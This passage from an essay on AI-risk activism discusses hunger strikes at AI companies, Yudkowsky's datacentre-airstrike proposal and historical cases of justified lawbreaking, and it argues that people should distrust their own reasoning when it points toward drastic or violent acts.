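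Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who shared the strikers' fears. In a 2025 online discussion, one of them praised the strikers' courage but said that a few outsiders could not make a company give in by striking. The critic said a strike might show the public that someone was afraid, but not why the fear was justified. The critic added that most people who think they have to choose whether to sacrifice their lives for a cause are mistaken, and that their reasoning should be presumed wrong, especially when people who share their values disagree with them. This is nearly Yudkowsky's injunction, applied to harming oneself.

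A reader replied that he would die to reduce the risk of extinction by quite a small percentage, and called the mathematics trivial. It is trivial if we only count lives, since one death is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in eight billion. The problem is that so low a threshold would justify almost any sacrifice that might help. The reader thought the usual moral limits mostly disappear when a person risks only his own life, and compared this to researchers who experiment on themselves. Someone else answered that enough people have martyred themselves uselessly to justify a rule against it, and feared that suicidal people would find in AI risk a reason to die instead of getting help.

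Trazzi defended his strike. He had asked only that DeepMind publicly promise to stop developing its most advanced models if the other major companies did too, and he said he had thought hard about whether the strike would do good. An acquaintance had told him beforehand that a company should ignore a striker who isn't willing to die, and that a striker who did die would throw away years of useful work. Another participant viewed the strike more favourably after learning that Trazzi had talked with sympathetic DeepMind staff.

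These disagreements are mostly about whether hunger strikes work. The case for distrusting the striker's reasoning depends on how far he means to go. Callender's companion Sky Parker planned a four-day fast, which is unlikely to do a healthy adult lasting harm. In a strike without a firm end, hunger may weaken the judgement the striker needs in order to stop. Callender also uses his own suffering to put pressure on others, though Anthropic, unlike a victim of violence, can still refuse. He expects a strike of 40 days or more to bring the company bad publicity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*.

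### The sentence about an airstrike

In a March 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky proposed a worldwide ban on training the most powerful AI systems. To enforce it, he told governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such training.

Opponents have since quoted him as calling for "bombing datacenters", and even for "nuking" them. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he says he wrote neither phrase and that people who attribute them to him are lying. He meant that states should use force to protect a ban that was already working, not that a private citizen should attack a data centre in his own country while all the others kept running. When he objects, critics answer that the difference isn't important, and he replies that they wouldn't bother to change the words if it didn't matter.

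He is right that "bombing datacenters" is a misquotation, because it leaves out who would do the bombing and what would have to happen first. Those facts distinguish a policy from a crime. But readers who quoted him accurately also found the proposal alarming. One pointed out that it covered countries that had never signed the agreement, so it went well beyond enforcing a treaty on its members. Another thought this was exactly the time to take the warnings against naive utilitarianism seriously. A defender compared the proposal to the ban on biological weapons, and said that a country that openly built such weapons might face military action whether or not it had signed.

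The proposal uses the same kind of calculation as a private plot. Suppose an unmonitored data centre has a 5% chance of killing all eight billion people, which is 400 million expected deaths, and that destroying it would remove that danger but have a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a billion people, which is 100 million expected deaths. The strike looks worthwhile. But if the data centre's chance of killing everyone is only 1%, the danger amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and the strike does more harm than good. Experts' estimates of the risk from AI differ by much more than the difference between 1% and 5%.

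### Predictable force and the case of Charles I

Yudkowsky's 2026 essay explains why he treats state force differently from private violence. He accepts that a bullet does the same damage whether or not the shooter wears a uniform. But in a well-run state, violence comes from a short list of sources whose rules people can learn, so they can avoid it. A person who pays his taxes, for example, can expect not to be shot over them. Private violence has no such list. He says he wants Sam Altman to fear only the force of his country, state, county and city, like everyone else, with a law against building superintelligence added to the rules.

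He applies this to countries as well. If North Korea built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, he would want other powers to warn it plainly that they would destroy the site with conventional weapons unless it was shut down. He thinks vague threats are dangerous, and mentions a theory that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he mistook polite British warnings for weakness. He also rules out using nuclear weapons against the site. The taboo against their first use is something like an ethical injunction for states, and he calls it one of the great achievements since 1945.

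A reader of the essay agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but denied that this matches the distinction between states and private people. The reader argued that when the English Parliament went to war with King Charles I in the 1640s, its force was legitimate because it kept to rules the king was breaking, not because it was already part of the state. States can also be unpredictable, for instance when officials choose which offenders to prosecute. The reader added that people with nowhere to turn will defend themselves, and that we shouldn't hope that sane people will hold back from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone.

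The history supports the reader's main point, since a uniform or an office doesn't make force predictable, but it does little to support a lone attacker's case. Parliament published its grievances and raised an army openly, and many people could judge its case before they joined. If an attacker tells no one his plans, others can't learn what rules he follows. The word "seem" also obscures the difficulty, because the injunction is for people to whom violence seems justified.

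Parliament's victory also fits Yudkowsky's 2008 essays uncomfortably well. The army expelled members of Parliament who wanted to negotiate with the king, and those who remained set up the court that condemned him to death in 1649. Four years later Oliver Cromwell, the army's leading general, dissolved Parliament by force and became Lord Protector.

Other readers argued over the American Revolution, which people now celebrate even though it was illegal under British law. One suggested that political violence is useful only when people have no alternative such as elections. Opponents of AI companies may be losing, but they still have elections.

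### Whether governments reason any better

By the features in the table, a government's decision to bomb a data centre should attract a great deal of distrust. Officials have the same brains as everyone else, and they already hold power. Governments also plan military strikes in secret, and the deaths that result can't be undone.

The main difference is that a government can have more outside checks. Ministers, generals and allies may all have to agree, and voters can later remove the people who decided. These checks reduce the unilateralist's curse inside a country but don't remove it between countries. Suppose nine governments could each destroy a suspected data centre, and that each has a 20% chance of wrongly deciding to do so. If any one of them may act alone, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is

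1 − 0.8⁹ = 87%.

If a majority must agree and their errors are independent, the chance falls to about 2%. This is a good argument for settling by treaty who decides, rather than leaving the decision to whichever government is most frightened.

In practice, several governments can make the same mistake. The United States and Britain led an invasion of Iraq in 2003 because they believed it had weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. A search for a secret data centre would rely on the same kinds of intelligence. Defenders of Yudkowsky's proposal can point to Israel's airstrikes on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, neither of which started a war. But some historians think the 1981 strike pushed Iraq into a larger and more secret nuclear programme.

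So governments probably reason better than lone plotters when a decision has to survive open argument, and not much better when a few officials make it in secret. Yudkowsky's test of predictability helps people avoid state force, but a clearly written law could pass that test and still rest on a mistaken forecast of the danger.

### The Norwegian ferry

The argument for the injunction would be too broad if it condemned every secret and violent act, because hardly anyone thinks all such acts are wrong. Yudkowsky gives the example of the ferry *Hydro*, which Norwegian saboteurs sank on 20 February 1944. By his account, 18 people died and 29 survived. Knut Haukelid, the saboteurs' leader, considered warning the friendly watchman, but decided that this might endanger the mission and shook his hand instead.

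The sinking had most of the warning signs in the table. It killed civilians and was irreversible, and the saboteurs hid their plan even from a man who was helping them. Yudkowsky will not condemn their choice, though he desperately hopes never to face one like it.

But the saboteurs didn't rely only on their own judgement. Before the sinking, the resistance radioed commanders in London to ask whether the result would justify the likely German reprisals, and the commanders replied that the heavy water had to be destroyed. The commanders knew more about the German programme and belonged to a government at war. The saboteurs also gained no power, and they picked a Sunday, when fewer people would be travelling. An attacker who compares himself to Haukelid usually has no such commanders to ask, and if he asked the leaders of his movement, they would tell him to stop.

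The sinking of the *Hydro* is also weak support for allowing exceptions. It was reasonable given what the Allies knew at the time, but if Yudkowsky is right that Germany wouldn't have built the bomb anyway, it saved nobody. If the benefit is this doubtful in a case that people cite as a true exception, a plotter with worse information should expect the benefit of his own act to be even more doubtful.

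### Lawbreaking that people now honour

Harriet Tubman escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1849 and went back about 13 times to lead some 70 people to freedom. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, anyone who helped an escaped slave could face six months in prison and a fine of $1,000. Americans now teach her story to children. A rule against all serious lawbreaking, or one against acting in secret, would have forbidden her rescues.

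The features in the table give a better answer. Tubman's secrecy protected people from capture. The only people who lost by a successful escape were slaveholders, who had no right to what they lost. Those she led had more at stake than anyone, and they could judge the plan themselves before joining her. She didn't need a long argument or a forecast, because she could see the wrong directly and each escape helped the people who got away, whether or not slavery ended.

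John Brown, who also fought slavery, is a harder case. In 1859 he led an armed raid on a federal arsenal at Harpers Ferry, Virginia, hoping to start a slave uprising. No uprising followed, and Virginia hanged him. But the raid frightened the South and may have hastened the war that ended slavery, so some people think he was proved right by later events. If the raid did hasten the war, it helped end slavery in a way he hadn't planned, and the war killed hundreds of thousands of people. An injunction against killing would have stopped Brown but not Tubman. Anyone who thinks Brown was right has to count stopping him as a drawback of the injunction.

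Such exceptions also look easier to recognise in hindsight than they were at the time, because people remember the lawbreakers whose causes won. Someone deciding beforehand knows only that he feels as sure as Brown did, and many people whom nobody honours felt just as sure.

### Whether the injunction protects the powerful

A critic could say that the injunction restrains only people without power. A company may lawfully build something that could kill everybody, while a person who blocks its door for an afternoon goes to jail. Kaufmyn made the same complaint when she said she wasn't the one who should be in jail. Yudkowsky partly concedes this when he says that predictable laws can be terribly unjust, and gives the example of a peasant who must hand over two thirds of his harvest.

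In principle, the injunction also applies to the powerful. A president who plans to cancel an election for the good of the country meets every condition in the table, and has more to gain than any protester. One objection is that the president has police to carry out his decision, so a rule that depends on self-restraint will hold back conscientious people more than ruthless ones. This is partly right, but the best reply is that violence doesn't reliably favour the weak either.

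How much people lose by following the injunction depends on what else they can do. An enslaved person in 1850 could achieve almost nothing by lawful means. In a democracy, opponents of AI can strike, sue, campaign and accept arrest at peaceful protests. If a government took those options away, people would still have reasons to distrust their own conclusions, but force would be justified more often, so a conclusion in favour of it would be less likely to be a mistake.

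Defenders of the injunction mainly reply that people can rarely recognise a true exception in advance. Tubman could, and so can a passer-by who stops a stabbing, but someone who wants to attack an AI company must make predictions about machines that don't exist yet and about how the world would respond to the attack.

### People who build dangerous AI for the greater good

The same distrust should extend to people who build AI that they consider dangerous. Building it is legal, so it isn't a drastic act in the sense that fraud and murder are. But if their own warnings are right, a mistake could irreversibly harm everyone. They also do much of the work in private, and it brings them great power and wealth. Anthropic, which warned investors that AI could end humanity, reached a valuation of $1.7 trillion on its first day of trading. By these criteria, its founders have more reason to doubt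 their conclusions than a hunger striker outside their office.

According to Tom's Hardware, most defenders of recursive self-improvement say that if one company or country stopped, a rival would continue. Even if that is true, a company can conclude that joining in helps only if it also believes it will be more careful than the rivals it displaces or influences. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, and all five profit from the belief. The developers Critch describes, who would use their AI to shut down everyone else's, would need to trust themselves even more.

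An automatic prohibition makes sense for political murder but is harder to defend for AI companies. They also make useful products, and their case for making them doesn't rest entirely on saving the world. Very few lawful businesses end in disaster, so the base rate is far lower than for political murder. And a company that stopped because it distrusted itself might have been the careful one.

However, a company building AI can have outsiders check its reasoning, which someone plotting a drastic act has to avoid. The company can show its evidence to regulators and independent scientists before it trains a more powerful system, and agree in advance to stop if they object. If it believes its work could kill everyone and still keeps the final decision for itself, it is asking the public to trust it more than, by Yudkowsky's argument, anyone should trust themselves.
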